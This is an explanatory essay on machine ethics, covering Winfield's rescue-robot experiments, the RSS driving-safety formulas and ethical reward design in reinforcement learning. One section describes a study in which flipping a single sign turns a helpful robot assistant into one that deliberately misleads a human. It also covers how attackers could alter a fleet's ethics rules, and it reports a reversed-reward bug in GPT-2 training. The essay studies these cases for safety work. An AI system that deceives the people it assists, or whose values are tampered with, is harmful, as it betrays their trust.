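*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) uses a physical robot to test a procedure that calculates at the moment of action. The paper starts from a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot simulates each action open to it and rates the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

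| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here the person does better only if the robot moves ahead and to the right, so it causes a minor collision to prevent a fall. Winfield and colleagues compare this rule to the part of Asimov's first law that forbids harm through inaction, though they don't suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

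They tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square. A second robot played the human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. The rescuer received every robot's position from an overhead tracking system, and its simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. Each half-second therefore allowed 300 seconds of simulation, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 possible actions.

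When the rescuer was alone in the arena, it always steered around the hole to its goal. When one other robot was in danger, the rescuer left its path and got in that robot's way, triggering its collision avoidance and turning it aside. This worked in every run.

Then the team added a second robot in danger, as far from the hole as the first. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield could see in the videos of the failures that there had been time to save one. The rescuer set off towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and reached neither, which Winfield called dithering.

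Bales's distinction between a standard and a decision procedure fits these runs well. The standard, least harm to the humans, was fine, but the procedure reapplied it every half-second, and nothing held the robot to its previous choice. A simpler robot that finished each rescue it started would probably have saved more people.

One more written rule ("stay with the first until it is safe") might have stopped the dithering, so this result isn't a fair argument against written procedures in general. The team deliberately left out a tie-breaker because they wanted a balanced dilemma and thought ethicists should decide on such rules. They never ran a trained policy in the same arena, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have done better.

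### Do machines need moral reasoning at all?

Critics drew a different lesson from the 14 failures. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, quote Miller and colleagues, who argued that a more capable robot would solve the problem and a more ethical one would not. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) state this view most broadly in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally without live human input and goes beyond safety and security.

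Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and that nobody proposed giving either a conscience. If a machine is too complex to predict, they argue, people can restrict where it operates. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but it only plays Go. Machines can also work in life-and-death settings without a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves the decision to the operator. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

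They also doubt that designers could specify the right behaviour. In one example, a woman has been drinking with her partner, he becomes violent, and she runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. The example shows how much depends on context. But a breathalyser lock is an ordinary safety device that does no moral reasoning, so the example counts at least as much against relying on safety features as against moral machines.

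Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They list three situations where safety runs out:

- Doing nothing would allow harm, as when someone falls into a river near a robot.
- The safety of one person conflicts with that of another, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine to go round.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

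Even then, they would build a moral agent only where handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their standard example is a road emergency. In one of the replies that Poulsen and colleagues collected, Adam Poulsen would design a surgical robot only for safety, because ethical deliberation could disrupt the operation, but would let a care robot adapt to each patient's values within preset limits.

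These replies establish that somebody has to make a moral choice, but not that the machine must make it while acting. Designers could decide beforehand how to weigh a pedestrian against a passenger and build the answer into the training objective. Formosa and Ryan allow for this, since they would potentially count a neural network trained on ethical data as an explicit agent. The patient who refuses medication is the better argument for a run-time procedure, because the right response depends on what that patient values, which no designer can know in advance.

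As late as July 2025, Winfield wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that there were no real-world ethical robots and probably would not be for some years, so a moratorium would have had little to stop.

### One changed line

Winfield had his own reason for turning against the idea. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) set up a guessing game with two humanoid robots. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct, and the other played an assistant who knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. The predictions assumed that the human would always follow the assistant's advice.

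The program then scored where each player would end up:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

Here d is the player's final distance from the wrong button. If the buttons are a metre apart (an invented figure), a player who ends at the wrong one scores about 0.08 and a player who ends at the right one scores almost 1. Write q_h for the human's score and q_e for the assistant's own. One line of code determined what the assistant tried to make as large as possible:

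| Assistant | Value it maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Egoistic | q_e | Went to the right button itself and ignored the human |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

Suppose the human is walking towards the correct button. For the aggressive assistant, doing nothing is worth about −1 and pointing to the wrong button about −0.08, so it gives bad advice. The minus sign alone produces this result. The assistant already had everything else it needs to cheat, such as knowledge of the game, a prediction of what the human will do and the human's trust, because it uses the same things to help her.

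In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield lists people who might change the line: a dishonest manufacturer, a user or technician with access to the settings, or a hacker who alters a whole fleet of cars at once. Encryption and checks against a secure server would help, but he doubts they would stop a determined attacker. He grants that hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics, but thinks those cars would be much harder to turn into weapons, because explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules. Two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but by 2018 he seriously doubted that driverless cars should have ethical decision-making at all.

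Trained habits are harder for a hacker to reverse because a finished network has no line of code that states its ethics, but the training code does have such a line. In the cyclist example, reversing the penalty for everyone's risk turns a loss of 9.5 points into a gain, and overtaking becomes worth 17.5. In 2019, a bug flipped the sign of the reward while OpenAI researchers were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. By the time they noticed, the model had learned to write fluent text of the sort that people had rated worst.

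To do this to a car, a hacker would have to retrain the network and install the new version, which is much more work than editing a rule. Trained habits offer no such protection against a dishonest manufacturer, who trains and installs networks anyway. They also make tampering harder to see. An inspector who compares two versions of a rule file will find the new minus sign, whereas any routine update can change millions of a network's parameters.

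The damage also depends on how much control the module has. Vanderelst and Winfield's module could choose any of the assistant's actions, so reversing it produced an adversary. A shield that can only block overtaking is less useful to an attacker. If reversed, it would block overtaking when there was plenty of room and allow it when there wasn't. This would make the car drive carelessly, but wouldn't give it the ability to seek out cyclists.

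## How does responsibility-sensitive safety turn careful driving into formulas?

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is the most developed written standard for automated driving. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. Like the shield for cyclists, much of it concerns when a car must brake or stop moving sideways.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what was reasonable after an accident, one case at a time. A car has to know beforehand, in metres and seconds. RSS begins with five common-sense rules:

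1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The Mobileye team wanted rules that matched most people's sense of fault and that a mathematical proof could cover. They also worried about overly cautious driving. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to slow down would wait a very long time in heavy traffic and hold up everyone behind it.

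A computer can apply a rule against driving recklessly only if "recklessly" is replaced with a measurable condition. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that the car must be able to check this condition instantly from current positions and speeds, and that the condition must guarantee that a known response will keep the car out of a collision from then on.

### The distance behind another car

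The first rule is the easiest to formalise. In a single lane where nobody reverses, the rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate b_max. The rear car speeds up at a rate a for the t seconds it needs to respond, then brakes at a gentler rate b_min.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r t metres at its original speed plus at²/2 from speeding up, and it ends up at a speed of v_r + at. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres, so the rear car needs another (v_r + at)²/(2b_min). The front car also travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The minimum distance is therefore

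$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r t + \frac{a t^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket turns a negative result into zero, which matters when the front car is much faster. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

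Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | With b_min = 4 m/s² | With b_min = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time, at its original speed | 20 m | 20 m |
| Extra distance from speeding up | 1 m | 1 m |
| Rear car while braking | 60.5 m | 40.3 m |
| Front car while braking (subtracted) | −25 m | −25 m |
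| **Minimum distance** | **56.5 m** | **36.3 m** |

### Whose risk do the parameters accept?

Both columns describe the same road at the same speed. The distances differ by 20 m only because of different assumptions about how hard the rear car will brake. The longer distance is a gap of 2.8 seconds and the shorter one is 1.8 seconds, a little under the two seconds that many driving instructors teach.

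If a car keeps a gap of 36.3 m but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, in the worst case it hits the stopped car at about 46 km/h. Whoever picks 6 m/s² has judged this combination of events rare enough to accept in exchange for shorter gaps and more cars on the road. The people in the front car bear part of that risk without a say in the choice.

The assumption about how hard the front car can brake matters in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a very large b_max covers more of what real cars might do but makes driving extremely defensive. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as a stationary object and stay 81.5 m back. They want regulators to set the values, and they suggest different ones for robots, which usually respond faster than people, and for wet or icy roads. Hasuo quotes an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds and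 the same rates as in the first column. The shorter response time alone would cut the distance from 56.5 m to about 34 m.

Responsibility-sensitive safety sometimes bases its standard of reasonable driving on what drivers already do. On a motorway, the car ahead might be hiding a stationary one. To be ready for that at 30 m/s with strong brakes, a car would have to stay about 45 m back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that gap as too defensive because drivers commonly leave much less. Their reason is fair if the goal is to fit into traffic, but it carries over whatever risk human drivers have got used to.

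Other researchers find RSS too cautious for some purposes. *ScenePilot* (2026), a system that generates dangerous scenes for testing automated cars, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. Its designers think this suits cars on the road but hinders the search for near-crash situations. Caution can also be self-defeating in dense traffic, because a gap of 56.5 m encourages other drivers to pull in, and the automated car has to fall back each time.

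### Danger, proper response and blame

Two cars can collide only if they are too close lengthwise and sideways at the same time, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both distances are below their minimums. Cars travelling side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, but they are not in danger while there is enough sideways room between them.

The minimum sideways gap follows the same logic as the following distance. Suppose a car is level with a cyclist, and each might drift towards the other, speeding up sideways at 0.5 m/s² for a second before correcting at 1 m/s² (invented values). Each moves 0.375 m, so with a buffer of 0.1 m the minimum gap is 0.85 m. The fixed 1.5 m rule is much stricter. RSS would require that gap only if someone assumed a cyclist who swerves more sharply.

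When a situation becomes dangerous, responsibility-sensitive safety assigns each car a *proper response*, which depends on which distance became too short last. If one car has crept up behind another, the lengthwise distance became too short last. The rear car must then brake by at least b_min once its response time is over, and the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If a car cuts in from the next lane, the sideways distance became too short last, so that car must stop moving sideways. The driver who stayed in lane doesn't have to act at first. But if the other car keeps coming, the fifth rule requires that driver to brake or swerve, provided this puts nobody else in danger.

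A car that has pulled out to pass a cyclist is driving towards oncoming traffic, so it and any oncoming car must both be able to stop. Under RSS, the overtaking car must brake harder because it is on the wrong side of the road. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the oncoming car brakes at 4 m/s² and the overtaking car at 6 m/s², they need about 143 m between them.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to crash types from the American road-safety agency, assigns blame to whoever did not make the proper response. Having priority is not a complete defence. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so, and for a pedestrian who steps out against a red light while the car is far enough away. If the car is already too close when the pedestrian steps out, it is not to blame.

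Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility for some crashes is unclear. Suppose a car follows a van at a safe distance, and the van swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The following car has traffic on both sides and hits the stationary car. The following car's driver was entitled to assume that the van was keeping a proper distance from whatever was ahead. The van broke a rule by not keeping that distance, but it wasn't involved in the collision.

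### Why universal compliance prevents crashes

The proof works by induction, starting from any moment when the situation between two cars is safe. They cannot collide while it stays safe, because both distances would have to fall below their minimums first. If it becomes dangerous, both cars respond properly, and the minimum distances leave enough room for them to finish responding before they touch. Either the danger passes or the cars stop moving towards each other. Once they are at a safe distance again, the same argument applies, and so on for as long as they drive.

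The argument covers heavy traffic because a car can work out its duty to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. This works only if the duties are chosen so that they don't conflict. For example, a duty to speed up whenever someone came up fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They conclude that no collisions occur if everyone complies, and they call this "utopia". Hasuo thinks this is unrealistic because not all human drivers will comply.

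Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the lengthwise part by machine, for cars going the same way and for cars approaching each other. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. For two cars going the same way, the key step was to show that one inequality stays true throughout:

$$x_1 + \frac{v_1^2}{2\,b_{\min}} \;\le\; x_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

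Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the rear and front cars, and v₁ and v₂ are their speeds. In words, if both cars braked now, the rear one would stop behind the front one. Strauss and Mitsch then derived specific controllers from the general model and translated them into Python in a way that preserves the proof. They also generated monitors that check whether a car still behaves like the model, since the proof no longer applies if, say, the tyres lose grip.

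No machine can check that RSS captures the duty of care. Hasuo argues that a car following the proper response obeys the five rules, but he says this is not strictly a theorem because the rules are informal.

### What the car has to see

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than their figure for human drivers. To demonstrate this through road testing alone, a company would need to drive for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. The researchers want to replace most of that testing with a proof.

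The RSS account of planning begins by assuming perfect sensing, but small errors can matter a lot. In one of its examples, a stationary car is 150 m ahead. A sideways error of 5 m is less than 3.5% of that distance, but it can determine whether the obstacle appears to be in the lane or on the verge. A car approaching at 30 m/s must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately if the obstacle is in its lane, and must not brake hard if the obstacle is on the verge. If the car gets this wrong, it will apply RSS correctly to an incorrect description of the road.

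"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes using at least two independent sensing systems. If each one fails about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. By the paper's estimate, this reduces the testing needed to roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The reduction depends strongly on the failures being unrelated, but heavy snow can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

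### Why Mobileye kept safety out of the learning

Mobileye uses machine learning for driving decisions too, so it could have trained its cars to avoid crashes by penalizing them heavily enough in training. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua gave a statistical argument against this approach in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), a year before RSS.

Suppose a trip that ends in an accident earns a reward of −r, and every other trip earns something between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly the car completed its manoeuvres. Accidents happen with probability p, so they lower the average reward by pr. If pr is tiny, a reckless policy that completes slightly more overtakes will score better than a careful one. To prevent this, r must be much larger than 1/p. But a rare, enormous penalty makes the reward vary wildly from one trip to the next. Their lemma gives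 a lower bound on the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; p r^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \;\approx\; p r^2$$

The average of R² is at least pr², because accidents alone contribute that much. The average of R is at most pr + (1 − p) in absolute value. Variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which gives the bound.

If the probability of an accident on a trip, p, is one in a billion and the penalty, r, is 10 billion points, accidents lower the average reward by 10 points, enough to discourage recklessness. The variance is about 100 billion, so the standard deviation is more than 300,000 points, while the rewards for everything else the car should learn lie between −1 and 1. Estimating the average reward to within about a point would take some 100 billion trips. The algorithm would need a billion trips on average to encounter even one accident.

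Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it later. This would keep an untrained policy from learning to stand still, but accidents would still be rare. A cost limit removes the need for a huge penalty, but the algorithm still can't estimate how often accidents happen until some have occurred.

The 2016 design therefore splits the driving policy in two. A trained network chooses what the paper calls desires: a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. An ordinary planning program then looks for the path that best fits those desires without leaving the road or coming close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. Because these constraints are hard, the planner won't carry out a dangerous desire.

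Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and many must cross to the other side within a short distance. They first trained the network to imitate human drivers, then improved it in simulation over ten rounds, with two groups of cars taking turns to learn. They describe the result as a demonstration because it relied on the company's own software and data, and they left comparison with other methods for later.

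The lemma is sound, but it applies to a reward that depends on accidents occurring at their natural rate. Designers can stage dangerous scenes in a simulator far more often than they occur on the road. The 2017 paper counters that a simulator that is accurate for one policy may not be accurate for another. For example, once in a hundred million times, a new policy might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and nobody would have thought to simulate their reaction.

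Designers can also penalise something more common than a crash, such as following too closely. If that happens on 1% of trips, a penalty of 1,000 is already ten times 1/p, and the variance is about 10,000 instead of 100 billion.

### RSS inside the reward

Some recent work on reinforcement learning uses RSS in this way. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) builds a risk penalty for driving policies from the lengthwise and sideways RSS distances. It uses RSS instead of simpler measures, such as the time until two cars would collide at their current speeds, but acknowledges that Mobileye devised RSS as a safety framework, not as an estimate of risk. *PALCAS* (2026), a system in which roadside units send automated cars instructions on when to change lanes, speed up or slow down, also bases its safety reward on the RSS distances.

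A penalty of this kind gives the algorithm a training signal well before a crash, but the proof doesn't apply to the learned policy, because the policy can still give up distance to make progress. Of the three designs, this is still safety-only training, with a better signal than collisions alone.

Mobileye says engineers can apply RSS to any driving policy, which makes it a run-time procedure like a shield. Experiments that put RSS in the reward change what the policy learns, so they can't show what RSS adds at run time. A test comparing driving with RSS on and off would have to count delays as well as crashes.

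### Is this ethics?

RSS sets out what road users owe one another and who is at fault when something goes wrong. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, took this literally and translated part of it into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the version they used, an agent ought to bring something about if every one of its best available actions guarantees it. Their first formula for the first rule was

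$$\odot[\alpha\ \text{cstit}: \neg\varphi]$$

Here φ is a collision with the car ahead, α is the automated car, and "cstit" stands for a technical sense of "sees to it that". The formula means that the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens. This obligation lapses if a collision has become inevitable. Under a second version, the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing a collision, and this obligation remains even when a collision is unavoidable. The English rule can be read either way.

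The third rule was harder to formalize. It forbids taking the right of way but doesn't require anyone to give it, so everyone could comply by waiting forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a duty for the group to let someone go. One early formula also implied that a car skidding into a junction had a duty to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treated the freedom to change lanes without waiting for a perfect gap as a permission, so a car may drive assertively but never has to. They left out the fourth and fifth rules because they considered them too vague, although Mobileye's paper formally defines both.

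Their main criticism concerns crashes between other people, because RSS holds a car responsible only for collisions between itself and someone else. In their logic, failing to refrain from helping to cause a crash is the same as helping to cause it, so they conclude that RSS permits a car to facilitate accidents between others. The van that swerved around a stationary car is an example. A defender of RSS could reply that no such accident would happen if everyone else complied, but that doesn't help much on a road with human drivers. The fifth rule doesn't cover these cases either, though it sounds as if it might, because its formal version applies only to a car that is itself in danger of the collision.

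RSS also gives very little guidance when some harm is unavoidable. Its formulas include speeds, distances and braking rates, but no term for how badly anyone would be hurt. Pedestrians have different parameters, which can give them more room, but a scrape with a lorry and a crash with a child count equally as failures to respond properly. If every remaining option hurts someone, RSS can be used to identify who broke a rule earlier, but it has no principle for distributing the harm.

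So I would call RSS an incomplete ethics of duty and fault. It also suits manufacturers. Hasuo notes that vague liability exposes companies to unexpected claims, and that RSS would limit that liability because a car that followed the rules would not be responsible for an accident. This may well bring safer cars sooner, but it is also a reason not to let the companies it protects set the parameters.

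### Standards, and when to break a rule

Hasuo singled out IEEE 2846 among the standards efforts where people were advocating RSS. The standard, which the engineering organisation IEEE published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not require RSS or set values for these assumptions, so it does not settle the choice between 36 m and 56 m.

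The United Kingdom has taken a less mathematical approach. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car travels legally under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard allows for occasional infractions but doesn't necessarily permit deliberate ones.

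Careful drivers sometimes break rules on purpose. The law already allows some exceptions. In Britain, for example, a driver may cross a solid white centre line to overtake a cyclist doing 10 mph or less if the road is clear. Other exceptions depend on judgement. In a 2018 consultation on automated cars, the Law Commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland asked whether a car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle through.

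Traffic rules exist largely to prevent harm, and the people who wrote them expected drivers to use some sense, which supports letting a car break a rule to avoid harm. But the car has to judge the harm correctly, and a software fault could make a whole fleet wrongly mount pavements, where a human driver's error would involve only one car. Pedestrians also rely on cars to stay off the pavement. A short list of exceptions with conditions that the car can check, like the one for slow cyclists, seems safer than general permission to break rules whenever the car predicts a benefit.

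RSS can favour breaking a traffic rule. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, the junction is empty, and a lorry is coming up behind too fast to stop. In RSS, a red light means that other traffic has priority, and here there is none to give way to. The lorry has failed to respond properly, and driving forward endangers nobody. Under the formal definitions, the fifth rule appears to require the car to go through the light.

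In other cases, reducing harm would mean breaking RSS. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), which proposes its own measure of causal responsibility, objects that RSS assigns responsibility badly when a driver's departure from the proper response benefits somebody. Suppose b_max is 8 m/s², and a child runs out 22 m ahead of a car doing 20 m/s whose brakes act at once. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop and hits the child at about 25 km/h. Braking at 10 m/s², it stops with 2 m to spare. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say a car should never brake harder than b_max, because the drivers behind rely on that limit.

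A careful and competent driver would surely brake as hard as possible. If the car behind was at the minimum distance of 56.5 m and everything else went as badly as RSS assumes, it would hit the first car at about 23 km/h. More likely, its driver would brake harder than 4 m/s² and stop in time. But if the cars did collide, under RSS the driver who saved the child would be at fault. A regulator could fix this case by raising b_max to 10 m/s², and every car travelling at that speed would then have to keep 61.5 m from the car in front.

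## How can ethical principles be built into reinforcement learning?

Responsibility-sensitive safety has no term for how badly a crash would hurt people, so designers who want a car to weigh harm must add that principle another way. Researchers in machine ethics have added principles to the reward, ruled out whole policies that violate them, and checked each action before the agent takes it. Most of the basic methods date from 2017 to 2022. Researchers tested them in small simulated worlds, often a grid where the agent moves one square at a time, and much of the work since then has aimed to make them usable in larger worlds.

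### How large must a moral reward be?

In the cyclist example, a car trained to account for everyone's risk still overtook when that saved 20 seconds. A larger penalty for risk would have made it wait. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, worked out how large an ethical reward must be to always outweigh the other rewards.

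In their method, the agent receives three rewards. R₀ measures progress on its ordinary task, R_N is a penalty for breaking a norm, and R_E is a bonus for praiseworthy acts. The designers combine them with a single ethical weight w:

$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

Suppose an agent has two options. One earns 10 points on the task but breaks a norm, so its ethical score is −1. The other earns 7 points and breaks no norm, so its ethical score is 0. If the reward is the task points plus the ethical score multiplied by a weight w, the first option is worth 10 − w and the second is worth 7. The second is worth more only if w exceeds 3. At exactly 3 the options tie, and the agent might learn either.

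The same comparison works for whole policies. Let V be a policy's expected total task reward and E its expected total ethical score. An ethical policy scores as high as possible on both norms and praise, and a star marks the ethical policy that does best on the task. The weight must satisfy

$$w > \frac{V - V^*}{E^* - E}$$

for every unethical policy. In the two-option case, the right-hand side is (10 − 7)/(0 − (−1)) = 3. A finite world has a finite number of policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so one of these thresholds is the highest. Any weight above it makes every optimal policy ethical.

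Checking every policy would take far too long even in a modest grid. The algorithm therefore computes only the policies that are best for at least one weight. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing the two most ethical policies in this smaller set is enough to find the minimum weight.

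Their test case is a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it out of the way, possibly hitting another agent, or take the time to push it to a bin. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and every step before that costs 1. Hitting the other agent costs 10 ethical points and using the bin earns 10. In the 2021 version, three policies were each best over some range of weights (later rewards count for less, so the totals are smaller than the raw points):

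| Policy | Task reward | Norm penalty | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Clears the path without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At a weight of 0.5, an agent would learn to respect its neighbour but leave the rubbish lying around. The researchers chose a weight just above 0.7, and an agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to use the bin.

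### What the guarantee requires

The proof applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. In the bin game, 5,000 rounds of practice were enough to find it, but there is no guarantee of the same for a large network that drives from camera images.

An ethical policy also has to exist, a condition philosophers call "ought implies can". The 2022 version counts a policy as ethical only if it never incurs a norm penalty, which excludes dilemmas where every option breaks some norm. If hitting a pedestrian breaks a norm and every car trip carries a tiny chance of doing so, the only ethical policy is not to drive. Designers could forbid only risks above 1% instead, but then whether a policy counts as ethical would depend mostly on the choice of 1%.

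Rare violations require very large weights. If the 10-point option breaks the norm only once in a thousand tries, its expected ethical score is −0.001, so the weight must exceed 3,000. The same difficulty led Mobileye to keep accident penalties out of its training.

The right weight also depends on the environment. If the tempting option gave a reward of 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 13, and an agent trained with a weight of 4 would break the norm.

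Later versions cover more agents and more values. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, extended the method to groups of agents. They tested it on a gathering game in which efficient agents should help inefficient ones survive. The exact method was so slow that they had to shrink the game to two agents on a 3 × 4 grid.

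*Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with a search. It trains a reference policy that always puts ethics first, then searches for roughly the smallest weight at which ordinary training with neural networks produces equally ethical behaviour. Early results cover five agents that each see only part of a full-sized map. The approximation makes the method much more practical, but it relies on trained examples, whereas the original had a proof.

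Mayoral-Macau hopes such environments will make alignment independent of who trains the agent, because any competent learning algorithm would learn to behave ethically if that earned the most reward. This would work for a shared simulator with a locked reward, but a company with its own simulator could change the weight.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, which handles several values in order of priority. In an example with an autonomous vehicle, the values were safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own goal), and changing their order changed how the vehicle behaved. The algorithm can enforce any order it is given, but people still have to decide whether comfort should come before reaching the destination.

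### Ruling out immoral policies

Some researchers would rather keep ethics out of the reward altogether. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object that small changes to a reward can have large and unexpected effects, and that adding minutes to moral violations treats them as the same kind of thing. They keep the task in the reward and turn the ethics into a test that a whole policy passes or fails:

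$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

V^π is the value of policy π for the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the moral principle. The cost limits used in safety training are a special case.

To find the best moral policy, a program solves for the expected number of times that the car takes each action in each situation. The reward and many moral constraints are weighted sums of these numbers, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem. The program needs a complete model of the city, including the probability of heavy pedestrian traffic on each road. Strictly speaking, this is planning, because the program learns nothing by trial and error, but reinforcement learning tries to solve the same optimisation problem from experience.

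Svegliato and colleagues encoded simplified versions of three moral theories:

| Theory | General rule | Version for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | Never enter a forbidden state | No speeding; a stricter version also forbids normal speed among many pedestrians |
| Prima facie duties | Keep the expected penalty for neglected duties within a tolerance | A small penalty for crawling along a quiet road, a larger one for driving too fast for the conditions |
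| Virtue ethics | Do only what a moral exemplar did in the same situation | Copy cautious drives; a stricter version also avoids highways and crowded places |

Philosophers might struggle to recognise some of these versions of ethical theories. An Aristotelian would want a virtuous driver to handle situations that no exemplar had met, but this version of virtue ethics rules out any action that isn't in the records.

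Ethics usually slows the car down, and the paper measures by how much. The *price of morality* is the largest loss of task value from any starting point:

$$\psi = \max_{s}\; \left| V^{\pi_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \right|$$

Here π_ρ is the best moral policy and π* is the best policy with no moral constraint. The task reward was based on travel time, so the price is roughly the extra travel time. On the first of three simulated routes, the price was 14.6% under a ban on speeding and 21.1% under the stricter ban. Under prima facie duties, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 lowered the price from 16.1% to 7.9%. When the policy copied an exemplar who avoided highways and crowded places, the price was 40.9% on that route and 94.4% on the second.

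The stricter divine commands and the simpler virtue ethics slowed the car by exactly the same amount on each of the three routes. Under both, the fastest permitted choice was normal speed when pedestrian traffic was light and low speed when it was heavy. Somebody watching the two cars could not tell which theory either one followed. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues raised this problem as an objection to trusting a machine's stated reasons.

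A car with a tolerance of 9 used it up on the first road, where it sometimes drove above the limit at random, and then drove carefully for the rest of the trip. This satisfies the constraint, which covers the whole drive, but people living on the first road might object that the speeding was concentrated there.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the same car in two ways, by changing its reward and by stating duties with a tolerance. The car could go fast in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and could never go fast in heavy traffic. Every policy built from duties met these requirements and was as quick as they allowed, while most of the reward-based policies either broke them or were needlessly slow. Stating duties also took less time, 24 minutes on average instead of 45.

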